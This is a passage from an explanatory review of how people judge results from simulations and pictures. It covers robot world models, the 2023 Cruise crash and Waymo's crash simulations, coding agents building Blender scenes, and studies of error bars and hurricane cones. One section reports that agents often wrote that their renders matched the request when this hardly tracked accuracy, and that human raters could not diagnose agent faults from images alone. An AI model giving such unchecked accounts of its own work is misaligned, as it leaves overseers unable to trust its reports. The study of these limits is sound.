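All six tasks use rigid objects. Jain and colleagues warn that soft objects and complicated contacts are still hard to simulate, and they don't consider PolaRiS a full replacement for real trials. Nishizawa and colleagues also found contact hard to simulate, so they made objects attach to the gripper automatically.

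### High correlations from generated video

Jain and colleagues also ran their policies in Ctrl-World, an open world model, and had people score the videos. Objects often changed unrealistically when the robot touched them, which made the videos hard to score. The resulting ranking of the policies had an MMRV of 0.22.

Studies in 2026 were more encouraging. *OSCAR* (2026) took the movements recorded in 65 real test sessions, covering seven policies, replayed them in its world model and used GPT-5 to judge the resulting videos. It reports a significant correlation between these judgments and real success. The policies had made those movements in response to real camera images, so the result doesn't show whether they would have moved the same way if they had seen the generated video instead.

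In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the harder closed-loop test. They took eight policies from RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robot arms, and started each simulated trial from the first camera images of a real RoboArena trial. The policy and the world model then interacted for 30 seconds, with no further real images. GPT-4o scored the 4,186 videos, and the policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The whole comparison took 100 hours on an H100, an AI chip.

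The results depended on the judge's instructions. World models sometimes make an object vanish, and yes-or-no scoring counts this as a failure by the policy. Jeon and colleagues instead used a scale from 0 to 5 that gives partial credit for what the robot did before the video went wrong. A policy that had already started handling the right object when the world model failed could score 4. They also told the judge to assess progress only from the two fixed cameras, because the wrist view contained more errors. With the full method, the rank correlation, which uses only the policies' positions in the two rankings, was 0.970. It fell to 0.922 with yes-or-no scoring and to 0.862 when the judge used the wrist view as well.

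Partial credit improves the ranking, but the score no longer estimates how often the robot succeeds. A policy that would have dropped the object a second later gets the same score of 4 as one that would have finished the task.

The choice of world model also matters. *BWM* (2026) compares six world models that evaluated the same five policies and reports correlations from 0.483 to 0.986. These are correlations with a physics simulator's results, so they measure how well one kind of simulation predicts another. Ctrl-World had the highest correlation, although it had misranked Jain and colleagues' policies on real scenes. The two studies used different scenes and scorers, and either difference could explain the contrast.

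### Why generated robots succeed too often

*MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, includes a case in which a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. Given a description of the failed attempt, the world model generated a video in which the robot picks the carton up cleanly. Nothing in the video looked wrong. *MiraBench* attributes the error to the model having seen mostly successful attempts in training.

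Robot recordings contain few failures because people make most of them to show a robot how to do a task. *DreamTrue* (2026) measures the effect using four policies, three two-handed tasks and an easy and a hard version of each task. People watched the generated videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded, and the researchers compared these judgments with the results in a physics simulator. For the baseline world model, the best-fitting line was

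generated success rate = 0.919 × reference success rate + 0.087

By this formula, a policy with a true success rate of 10% appears to succeed 18% of the time, while one with a true rate of 90% appears to succeed 91% of the time. The baseline model mostly inflated the success rates of weak policies, by showing failed grasps as successful. After further training on altered actions, the average error per condition fell from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. The overall bias was only +0.42 points because the remaining errors went in both directions and mostly canceled out.

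In comparisons with real robots, policies also tended to do better in simulation. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that two world models made tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality, though the researchers ran only five real trials per policy and task. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, tested four types of policy on four tasks and found slightly higher scores in simulation on three of the tasks.

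Ma and colleagues studied world models that more than 100 teams had entered in a public competition. They collected 324,000 short video segments and joined them into roughly 11,000 to 16,000 full attempts of 20 to 30 segments each. Three people scored each attempt on whether it ended like the real one and how realistic it looked. In a separate closed-loop test on four tasks, the competition models often overestimated the robot policies' success rates. GigaWorld-1, the researchers' own model, matched the real rates more closely, but they still list world models' tendency to underestimate failures during contact as a problem for the field.

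Video quality can be a poor guide to whether a world model is useful for evaluation. Ma and colleagues found that some common measures, including sharpness and how well objects keep their appearance, rose with the human scores. But background steadiness correlated at −0.45 with them, because a video in which nothing moves has a very steady background. The paper's headline claim of a 14.9% improvement in "evaluator-alignment metrics" refers to GigaWorld-1's lead over one competing model on an average of six video measures, including sharpness and visual appeal. It doesn't measure agreement with real robots' success rates.

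### Making the model pessimistic doesn't fix it

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports problems with two ways of making a world model less optimistic by showing it more examples labeled as failures. Training on new failures by the policy reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but the model then gave lower values to successful actions as well as failing ones. Labeling every altered replay as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded, also reduced optimism but made the model worse at telling good actions from bad. The difference between the values it gave them was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the researchers' own method.

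That method, CureWM, requires someone to carry out altered actions and record what really happens, which is some of the work that simulation was supposed to avoid. Its tests on real hardware covered only two objects on one robot.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the movements in successful recordings, for example by closing the gripper too late or moving the arm slightly off target. Their world model then generated several videos for each altered movement, and training rewarded those in which the robot followed the movement and the physics looked plausible. No real video of the altered movement exists, so neither reward measures whether the generated outcome is the one that would have occurred. A video of a late grasp, for instance, can look plausible whether the grasp barely succeeds or barely fails.

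World models can also underestimate success rates, as the one in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* did. Google DeepMind researchers found that it simulated small objects and contact poorly, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Such errors can spoil an attempt that would have worked. A world model may show a failed grasp succeeding, or lose an object halfway through a good grasp, and its success rates will be too high or too low depending on which error is more common. A fixed correction, such as subtracting 10 points from every score, therefore won't carry over from one model to another.

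### Edited scenes and safety tests

The DeepMind study compared 8-second generated videos with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot on five tasks. It ranked versions of a single policy, which is closer to what developers do every week than ranking policies from different laboratories. It is probably also harder, because the versions are more alike.

The researchers also tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to add a soft toy or a colored cloth to a photograph of the table, or to replace the object the robot had to move. A version of Veo, Google's video generator, filled in the views from the other three cameras, and the policy acted in the generated scene. The researchers then built the same scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that adding toys would lower the success rate least, adding a cloth would lower it more, and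 replacing the object would lower it most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. Comparing policies on new objects was harder because all of them did badly.

The videos also helped to explain failures. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana instead, and it made similar mistakes with other unfamiliar objects. The developers could not have learned from a success rate alone that the policy was ignoring the instruction.

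For the safety tests, the team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, choosing cases where nobody could tell from the photograph and the instruction alone whether the robot would act safely. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the simulated robot touched the hand after being told "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, it closed a laptop with scissors on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot showed the same unsafe behavior.

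The simulator therefore found real dangers without putting anyone at risk. The study doesn't report how many predicted dangers failed to appear in reality, or how many real dangers the simulator missed. Measuring the misses would require real trials of scenes the simulator had marked as safe. A false alarm wastes some time with props, but a missed danger could injure someone, so the safety tests are better at finding problems than at showing that a robot has none.

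### Few policies and familiar scenes

The high correlations come from small numbers of policies. BWM's own model scored 0.978 over five policies, which by the usual approximation is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.70 to above 0.99. That range is too wide to distinguish it from the models that scored 0.959 and 0.986. Jeon and colleagues' 0.989 over eight policies is more informative, with a range of about 0.94 to 0.998. A high correlation is also easier to get when the set includes very weak and very strong policies, so a developer choosing between two similar versions should expect less reliable results.

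Some studies increase the number of data points by combining tasks. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses three policies on 17 tasks, which gives 51 pairs of simulated and real success rates. Part of any correlation across these pairs comes from predicting which tasks are hard. A world model that gave all three policies the same score on each task could still achieve a high correlation, but it would be useless for choosing between the policies. The researchers checked their judge model more carefully than most studies do, comparing it with human labels on 48 real trials, half of them successes. The study's error estimates leave out variation from retraining the world model.

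*Physical Canvas* (2026) tests three policies on four tasks, with three batches of 20 scenes for each task. Adding information about the physical state to the world model's training raised the average correlation with real success from 0.602 to 0.885. The improvement was large for test tubes and blocks but minimal for a Rubik's Cube, where the correlation was already close to its maximum.

Familiar starting positions also help. Wang and colleagues drew all 20 starting arrangements for each task from the world model's training data. Jeon and colleagues tested less familiar conditions by editing photographs to look like spacecraft, mine tunnels and operating rooms. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard, which they used because nobody had run the robots in those settings. The result shows that changing the scenery hardly changed the simulated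 ranking, but the robots might rank differently in a real mine tunnel.

In a closed-loop test, each generated frame affects the policy's next movement, so a small error in a frame can also lead the policy into a situation that neither it nor the world model was trained on. Ma and colleagues found that in 40-second videos from several general video models, camera views drifted and objects lost their identity, even when the first few seconds looked good. Giving one model a memory of earlier frames helped considerably. Wang and colleagues' simulator runs for more than 10 minutes without breaking down, but they compared its predictions with real video over only 19.2 seconds. These errors probably affect weak policies most, because weak policies make more unusual movements and world models are trained on few failures.

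These studies are also too small to show how well simulators predict rare accidents. If a policy drops a glass in 2% of real trials, there is about a two-in-three chance that 20 trials will include no drops. A simulator that never showed a dropped glass would then appear to match the real results.

If a developer generates many candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, some of its lead may come from errors in the simulator. This risk is similar to the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. *World Models Dream of Success* reports no statistically established benefit from using the repaired model to pick the best of several candidate actions, even though the model's predictions had improved.

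The practical case for simulation is still strong. Every policy can start from the same position, a computer can run thousands of trials overnight, and Jeon and colleagues found that more trials over more varied scenes made their ranking more accurate. A developer with 20 versions of a policy can discard the 15 that score worst in simulation and use the available robot time to test the rest. Simulation errors can lead the developer to discard a good version and lose some performance, but if a bad version gets through, the real trials will probably reveal it before customers use it. For safety testing, the DeepMind researchers also recommend combining large-scale simulation with small, careful tests on hardware.

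## Driverless cars: a crash video, simulated crashes and the road record

Robot developers can check a simulated result by running the robot again, but a crash on a public road can't be rerun, and the officials who have to judge it usually see only the company's video and written report. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise and its regulators still disagree about what the company showed them the next day. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes between human drivers, and its cars have since driven enough miles to build a road record.

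### Nine seconds in San Francisco

The most detailed account of the Cruise crash comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California regulators, together with a reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In Exponent's reconstruction, the crash had four stages:

1. A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The Nissan was going about 22 mph and did not brake, and it threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car.
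2. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at 18.6 mph. It had begun to brake and steer only a quarter of a second earlier.
3. The car ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second.
4. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after first touching her.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The car drove on because its software classified the crash as a side collision. Just before the impact, the sensors used to locate the collision detected only the woman's raised leg. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a serious frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after the kind of side collision the software had registered. The car was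 already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The car stopped when one wheel turned differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

### The same video for different audiences

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second clip that ended before the car pulled forward. Staff slowed it down to make a 21-second version for reporters. The full 45-second video has views from nine cameras, one of which shows the car dragging the woman. Employees received a link to it at 6:28 the next morning. By then, an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had probably moved with her underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company's first meeting with officials.

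Cruise's staff planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

| Audience on October 3 | Video | What the audience learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | By a Cruise employee's account, an adviser noticed the car move again but didn't ask about dragging |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Full video, which cut out | Nothing in the meeting, but Cruise sent the file that afternoon |
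| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | Officials left unaware of it |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | None, and the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered one | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, without problems | They saw the car move and asked about it |
| Reporters | 21-second clip | Nothing |

The city officials watched the video as many as six times. Two of the four Cruise employees in that meeting had never seen it, and they also noticed the car start moving again. One compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning." So the video was clear enough for viewers to ask the right question when it played properly. The city officials also had an advantage over the other audiences, because firefighters had lifted the car off the woman the night before.

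At Cruise's meeting with NHTSA, the video kept freezing or going blank, and at least two participants recalled that the presenter paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. According to the meeting notes, NHTSA officials thanked Cruise and called the video "worth 1000 words." Someone also remarked that a car should never move while a person is trapped under it. Participants disagree about whether the presenter or an official said this first, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had done so.

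The sharpest dispute is over whether Cruise showed the California DMV the full video. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose any later movement. All but one of Cruise's participants told Quinn Emanuel that the DMV saw the full video, while the other remembered it as the DMV did. A forensic search of the presenter's computer could not settle the question. Ten days later, Cruise showed the DMV a different video, and an official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. This supports Cruise's account of which file it opened, but doesn't show that the file played to the end.

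Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that connection problems may well have hidden the dragging. Some participants recalled officials looking away in shock. Cruise's chief legal officer attended but said he left without knowing about the dragging, because he had been watching the officials' reactions. The firm did not interview any regulators, so its evidence comes mainly from one side. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

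The CPUC's analyst and Cruise's representative disagree about what he told her in a phone call. In a sworn declaration that the CPUC (2023) attached to its case against Cruise, the analyst stated that the representative told her the car had immediately stopped and did not offer her any video. He says he offered it and she declined. A colleague's written comment from October 10, before the dispute began, supports his account.

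Cruise's communications staff told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after" hitting the woman. The car had stopped for less than a tenth of a second before dragging her. The staff wrote the statement before they knew about the dragging, but kept giving it out for hours after they knew. The clip that went with it was accurate and corrected early news stories that had left out the Nissan. It was good evidence of who had started the crash, but it ended too early to show what the Cruise car did next.

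### What regulators did when they knew

On October 13 an NHTSA official told Cruise that the full video had worried many colleagues because the car had moved again after stopping. Three days later, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing this crash and three other incidents. It closed the investigation after Cruise recalled its fleet to change the software.

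The DMV's director had been due to visit Cruise on October 3 to discuss expanding its fleet. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said it was ending the commercial service because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Because the DMV gave both reasons, its order doesn't show what it would have done if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day.

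The financial penalties came later:

- The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reports as $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information.
- Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million. Its first two written reports had left out the dragging, even though NHTSA already had the full video when the first one arrived.
- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

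Ten months before that admission, Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Prosecutors accepted that technical problems had kept the footage of the dragging from playing in the video call, and the criminal charge concerned the written report. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging had drafted it. Cruise's rules required approval from the deputy general counsel, who considered the dragging the "biggest issue," according to a colleague's notes from that morning.

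### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

A simulated crash always runs to the end, and engineers can watch it from any angle. But they have to decide what the other drivers would have done.

When a human operator took over one of Waymo's test cars, nobody learned whether the car would otherwise have crashed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a "what if" simulation that starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover. The driving software uses the recorded sensor data to control the simulated car, and the simulator checks whether that car overlaps with another road user's recorded position.

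An overlap doesn't always mean a crash. If the simulated car brakes where the real one kept going, the recorded car behind may drive straight through it, because its recorded path doesn't change. In such cases, Waymo also simulates the other driver, using a model of normal human behavior. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this model as a subject of continuing research and says that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself.

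*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The researchers reconstructed how the vehicles had moved in 72 crashes, then reran the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the people involved, for a total of 91 simulations.

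In 52 of these, the software replaced the *initiator*, whose unexpected maneuver had led to the crash, and it avoided every collision. This is largely to be expected, because software that doesn't speed or run red lights won't start a crash that began that way. In the other 39, it replaced the *responder*, who had to react to someone else's mistake. It avoided 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8% were unchanged, and in all of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

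The responder result depends more on assumptions about other people. A car that approaches a junction more slowly arrives later, and the reconstruction can't show whether the other driver would then have waited or pulled out anyway and hit someone else.

Waymo's later tests also required a reference driver, a model of a human driver used for comparison. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) covers more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. One software release braked earlier than the previous version and had more simulated collisions. It still passed because the test compared it with the reference driver in the same scenarios. The earlier braking also changed when the reference driver began to take evasive action, so the standard of comparison changed with the software.

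### Two different figures of 82%

In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This figure matches the 82% from Arizona only by coincidence. The two figures measure different things for one company's system, so they can't be correlated the way robot researchers correlate simulated and real success rates across several policies.

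The Arizona study starts with crashes that human drivers had and estimates how many the software would have avoided. The road record counts all injury crashes per mile, including any that a human driver would not have had. If *a* is the share of human crashes that the software avoids, *h* is the number of crashes per mile for human drivers, and *n* is the number of new crashes per mile that only the software has, then

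reduction in the crash rate = *a* − *n*/*h*

Replaying human crashes can estimate *a* but gives no information about *n*. The dragging in San Francisco was new harm that belongs in *n*, because an attentive human driver would have stayed stopped. A simulation that counted only collisions would also have missed the dragging, because the car had already hit the woman.

Across all 91 Arizona simulations, the software avoided about 92% of the collisions. The gap between 92% and 82% doesn't give a real estimate of *n*, because the simulations cover fatal crashes in a single city, while the road study covers injury crashes in several cities, with newer software. If the two studies covered the same kinds of crash, the gap would imply new crashes at a tenth of the human rate.

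The road record also can't yet confirm the forecast for deaths. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million. With so few deaths expected, one more or one fewer would greatly change the result.

For injury crashes, the road record is much stronger evidence than the simulation, because the crashes really happened. The comparison with human drivers still depends on which drivers Waymo chose as comparable. Companies also write their own crash reports for NHTSA, and Cruise's left out the worst part of its crash. An omission like that distorts the description of a crash more than the number of crashes, because Cruise did report the crash.

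### A closed freeway lane

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety." Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that a widely shared clip showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such pause of the year.

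According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, so these incidents add nothing to its count of injury crashes. Even if they had caused injuries, the overall figure might barely have changed. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. They would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 194. If the fleet drives 27,000 of those miles through construction closures, and crashes there ten times as often as the average human driver, that adds about one crash, and the reduction still rounds to 82%.

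A simulation can cover construction closures in detail only if its designers include them and model how workers, police and other drivers behave there. The DMV did not need an estimate of the average risk to act on the freeway incidents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the agency's restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

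## Rendered scenes and forecast graphics: deciding from pictures of a result

The clip Cruise showed reporters ended before the car dragged the woman. A picture of a finished 3D scene isn't cut short like that, and anyone can see whether a car in it is inside a house, but not which line of code put it there. People often take graphics of uncertain results, such as error bars and hurricane maps, to mean something their makers didn't intend.

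### A house, some trees and a few cars

Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, had a coding agent build a scene in Blender, a program for 3D graphics. The scene needed a house in the middle, two or three trees and one or two cars. The agent had ready-made models of these objects but started without any functions for placing them. The work went in cycles:

1. The coding agent writes a script.
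2. A second agent runs the script and renders an image of the scene.
3. A person looks at the image, but not at the code, and comments on what is wrong.
4. A third agent saves the functions that worked, so that the coding agent can reuse them in the next cycle.

The person checked whether each scene contained all the objects and whether they stood on the ground, were clear of one another, and had plausible sizes. A run counted as a full success only if it met all four criteria. The researchers compared four sets of instructions.

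| Group | Instructions to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | General goals for the scene | 0 full successes in 10 runs |
| B | Numerical constraints and size ranges | 0 full successes in 10 runs |
| C | Specific algorithms, such as one for detecting collisions | 0 full successes in 10 runs |
| D | One fact about the code: leave the ground out of the collision check | Success within three cycles in 3 of 3 tests |

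In groups A, B and C, the agent failed the collision criterion in every run but regularly met the other three. It could program well enough, since in all four groups its functions for clearing the scene, importing objects and setting up lights closely resembled a human programmer's.

### One visible fault, several causes

The clearest example comes from group C, where the agent had instructions to check for collisions against "all mesh objects in the scene". A mesh is a surface made of small polygons, and the ground is also a mesh.

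1. The agent includes the ground in its collision check. Every tree that stands on the ground touches it, so the program rejects one position after another until it runs out of time. In the image, trees or cars are missing.
2. The person reports the missing objects. The agent rewrites the code that imports and places them, and leaves the house out of the collision check. The trees and cars appear, but objects overlap.
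3. The person reports the overlap. The agent puts every mesh back into the check, and the program times out again.

Each comment was accurate, and the fix was simply to check against the house and not the ground, but nothing in the image indicated this fix. Trees can also be missing because the import failed or because they were placed outside the camera's view. A car can overlap a house because the check leaves out the house or because the program measured the car before enlarging it. The person could describe the fault but couldn't tell which cause was responsible, so the agent guessed.

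In Lang and colleagues' theory, raters approve bad results because they can't see enough. Here the person correctly rejected every scene, but the limited view made their corrections useless.

The study used one evaluator, one task and one family of models (Claude). The researchers also stopped groups A, B and C after two cycles, while group D's tests took up to three. Group D's extra fact was the solution to this particular bug, and somebody had to understand the code to supply it. Group C's wording may have caused it to fail the collision criterion, because an agent that takes the wording literally will include the ground, but groups A and B failed that criterion too.

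Wang and Wang suggest showing the evaluator information from inside the program, such as timeouts and repeated collisions, next to the image, though they haven't tested this. A note that placement had timed out after hundreds of collisions with the ground would probably have been enough, without anyone having to read the code.

### Agents that check their own renders

An agent can look at its own renders and read its own code, so it should be better placed than Wang and Wang's evaluator. *VibePrevisBench* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 coding agents on 242 tasks. Each agent built an animated Blender scene from a script, photographs, an opening frame or a reference video, then rendered it as a rough grey video. A video generator can turn this kind of video into realistic footage. The benchmark's software reran the agent's code and compared positions, timing and camera work with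 a hidden list of facts. A judge model, Gemini 4, then watched the video to decide whether a viewer could recognize what the agent had got right.

The agents viewed 13 to 40 images per run on average, but viewing more images hardly improved their scores. For each agent, the researchers compared the third of runs with the most images to the third with the fewest. The first group had 3.3 times as many images, and the median gain was 0.8 points out of 100 after adjusting for task difficulty.

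The agent wrote that the render matched the request or looked right in 1,377 of the 2,582 runs with comments after a render. Camera-angle errors were 0.8 percentage points less common in those 1,377 runs, a difference within the margin of error (4.0 points less common to 2.1 points more common). Framing errors, which are easier to spot at a glance, were 2.1 points less common.

These are correlations, and agents may look more often when something is going wrong. The researchers also identified the "looks right" comments using a list of phrases that nobody checked by hand. In a more direct test, they removed every image from one agent's view on eight script tasks. Its score fell by 0.8 points on average, but the change varied so much between tasks that a moderate benefit from looking is still possible.

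The agents tended to err towards ordinary camera work. When the reference video used a low camera angle, they filmed at eye level 66% of the time, but they got the angle wrong in only 9% of eye-level shots. A normal-looking shot gives an agent little reason to compare it with the request.

One of the paper's examples is weaker evidence against the judge model than it seems. The task called for riders filmed at eye level, and the judge gave 95.5 to a video that an agent had filmed from high above. But the judge's instructions leave camera placement to other software, and the benchmark leaves facts that have already failed out of the judge's questions. The score therefore measures how recognizable the correct parts were.

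Scene data can also be misleading. In another example, a car was in frame and turning as requested, but it was so far away that it appeared only as a dot. Across all the agents, 36% of the required events were both correct in the scene data and clear in the video. Another 31% were correct in the data, but the judge found them unclear or couldn't recognize them. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the videos an average score of 61.1 and Gemini 4 gave them 75.3, but the 11 agents finished in the same overall order with either judge.

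Pictures hadn't helped, but when the researchers replaced the reference video with a written description based on the hidden facts, one agent's scene score rose by an average of 14 points across five tasks. The description had to come from someone who already knew the answer, as did group D's fact about the ground.

### Estimating from error bars and moving lines

People also have to judge results that could still turn out in several ways. Charts often show these results with an error bar, which has a mark for the average and a line covering, for example, 95% of the possible values.

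Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, recruited 288 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants saw charts of how much of substances A and B scientists had found in vials of seawater, and estimated how many times out of 100 a vial would contain more B than A. Each person used one of three displays:

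- *Error bars* marked the average and the range that covered 95% of vials.
- *Violin plots* were shapes that were wider at more common values.
- *Hypothetical outcome plots* were animations in which each frame showed the values for a single vial. The frame changed every 0.4 seconds, so viewers could count how often B was higher.

If A and B vary independently and follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, the correct answer is

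P(B > A) = Φ( (μ_B − μ_A) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Here μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread), and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. The same gap between averages can therefore mean very different things depending on the spread. The table shows the average error of people's estimates, in percentage points.

| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
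|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages 5 apart, wide spread | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| Averages 10 apart, medium spread | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| Averages 5 apart, narrow spread | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Averages 5 apart, wide spread, A and B rise and fall together | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| B higher than both A and a third substance | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

Many people who used the static charts answered below 50%, which can't be right when B has the higher average. Hullman and colleagues suspect that many didn't know how to make a good guess, and that some answered an easier question instead, such as how far apart the averages were.

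When A and B rise and fall together, the error bars look like those in the first row, only slightly higher on the chart, yet the correct answers are 85% and 59%. Error bars don't show whether two quantities move together, so even a statistician would get this case wrong. In the animation, viewers can see the two lines moving up and down together.

The animation was worse for some simpler questions. When people estimated the average level of one substance whose level varied widely, they were off by 9.6 parts per million with the animation and 2.1 with error bars, which mark the average. Viewers also see only a sample of the frames. The median number seen was 89, and even a perfect count of 89 frames would typically be off by about 4 percentage points when the true answer was 76%.

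### Paying for a better team

The seawater experiment asked people for estimates but gave them nothing to decide. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, asked for both, using a fantasy sports game with 622 participants on Mechanical Turk. Each chart showed a team's predicted score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for the player. Winning was worth $3.17 million, and the team had a 50% chance without the player. On average, paying is worth it if

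3.17 × P(win with player) − 1 > 3.17 × 0.5

The player therefore has to raise the chance of winning to at least 81.5%, which corresponds to the team scoring more with the player than without 74 times out of 100.

Participants underestimated the player's effect with every display. The smallest average error was 8.6 points, with *quantile dotplots*, which show the forecast as 20 dots that each stand for a 5% chance. The average error was 12.4 points with smooth density curves, 14.0 with animated outcomes and 14.8 with simple intervals.

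The animation's big advantage had disappeared. Its benefit depends on viewers counting how often the two lines swap places, and only 19 of the 121 animation users whose descriptions the researchers analyzed said they did this. The two experiments also calculate error differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

The decisions depended heavily on how spread out the forecasts were. With narrow forecasts and no line marking the average, the typical participant started paying only 0.6 percentage points too late. With wide forecasts, they started 9.5 points too early, when the team had only about a 72% chance of winning with the player. Paying at that point costs about $300,000 in game money on average compared with not paying.

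This is probably because all the charts used the same axis. A player who is just worth the price moves the forecast by about 3 points on a narrow chart and about 10 on a wide one, so the same improvement looks about three times as large on the wide chart. Of the 442 people who described their method in enough detail, 62% mentioned the distance between the two forecasts but not their spread. Only 8% said they judged the distance relative to the spread.

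Adding a line for the average usually made decisions slightly worse, by about 2 percentage points. The display that gave the best estimates wasn't the best for decisions. Density curves without the line seemed to work best across narrow and wide forecasts, although no display removed the bias on wide charts. Many people who made poor estimates still made good decisions, perhaps because only the decisions affected their pay. Someone choosing a display for approvals should therefore test it on approvals, not only on how accurately people can read it.

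### A forecast cone that looks like a growing storm

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a white cone that widens along a storm's predicted path. According to the center's page on its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*, forecasters draw the standard cone from a circle around each predicted position, large enough to have contained 67% of the center's forecast errors over the previous five years. The cone widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead, and its width does not depend on the storm's size.

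Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, showed 182 students at the University of Utah a hurricane forecast drawn as either a cone or a set of lines, each showing one possible path. Among students who estimated the storm's future size, those who saw the cone chose a circle about 20% wider, on average, than those who saw the lines. Afterwards, 70% of the students who had seen the cone agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who had seen the lines.

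The lines caused a different mistake, which was to overestimate the damage at places under a line. In a second experiment, 43 students chose which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig closer to the middle of the forecast. When the closer rig lay on a line, students picked the wrong rig in only 12 of 688 trials. When the farther rig lay on a line, they wrongly picked it in 304 of 688. The lines are only a sample of possible paths, so a place between two lines can still be hit, and lying under a line doesn't add to a place's risk. Padilla and colleagues found the same error in a third experiment that let students answer "equal damage".

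Misreadings of the cone are also common in Florida. Evans, Broad and colleagues surveyed 2,847 residents for *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”* (2021). Of these, 44% wrongly thought the graphic showed the storm's size, and 40% thought it showed where damage would occur. Only 18% correctly answered all five questions about the whole graphic. In separate questions about the cone itself, 48% thought it showed every possible path of the storm's center.

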